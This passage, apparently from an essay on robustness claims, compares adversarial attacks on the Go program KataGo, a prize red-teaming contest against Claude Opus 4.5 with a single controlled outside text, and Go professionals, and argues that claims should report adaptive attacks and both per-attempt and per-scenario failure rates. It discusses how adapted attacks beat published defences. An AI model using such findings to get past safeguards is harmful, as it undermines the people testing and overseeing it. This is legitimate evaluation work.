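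A claim should also state whether the attackers could adapt to the defence, as the new adversaries in Go did. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which adapted attacks overcame 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports gave failure rates near zero.

The table shows what is known in three cases. The KataGo figures come from Tseng and colleagues, and the Claude figures come from Dziemian and colleagues.

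| | KataGo, May 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents tried | A newly retrained adversary | Contestants with prize money at stake | Other professionals, who mostly look for good moves |
| Access | Queries to the network, but not its weights | The conversation so far and control of one outside text | Published games |
| Budget | 9% of the victim's training compute | About 12,000 attempts | Unknown |
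| Worst result found | 75% of games lost at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | Failure in 13 of 37 scenarios, and in 0.5% of attempts | No known exploit that lets weak players win |
| Learns from a loss | Only if someone retrains it | Not during the test | Yes, but nobody has measured how quickly |

The two figures for Claude describe the same contest. The model looks almost immune when success is averaged over all attempts, most of which fail, but much less so when measured by the share of scenarios in which someone eventually succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real chances vary between scenarios, so a claim of robustness should include both figures.

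The entry for professionals is much weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because no attacker has had the access to them that researchers had to KataGo. Professionals can also learn from their losses, whereas an exploit that reliably beats a frozen program will keep beating it. For a person, or for a program that updates itself during play, as Tseng and colleagues propose, a claim should therefore state how many losses it takes before the exploit stops working and whether a small variation makes it work again.
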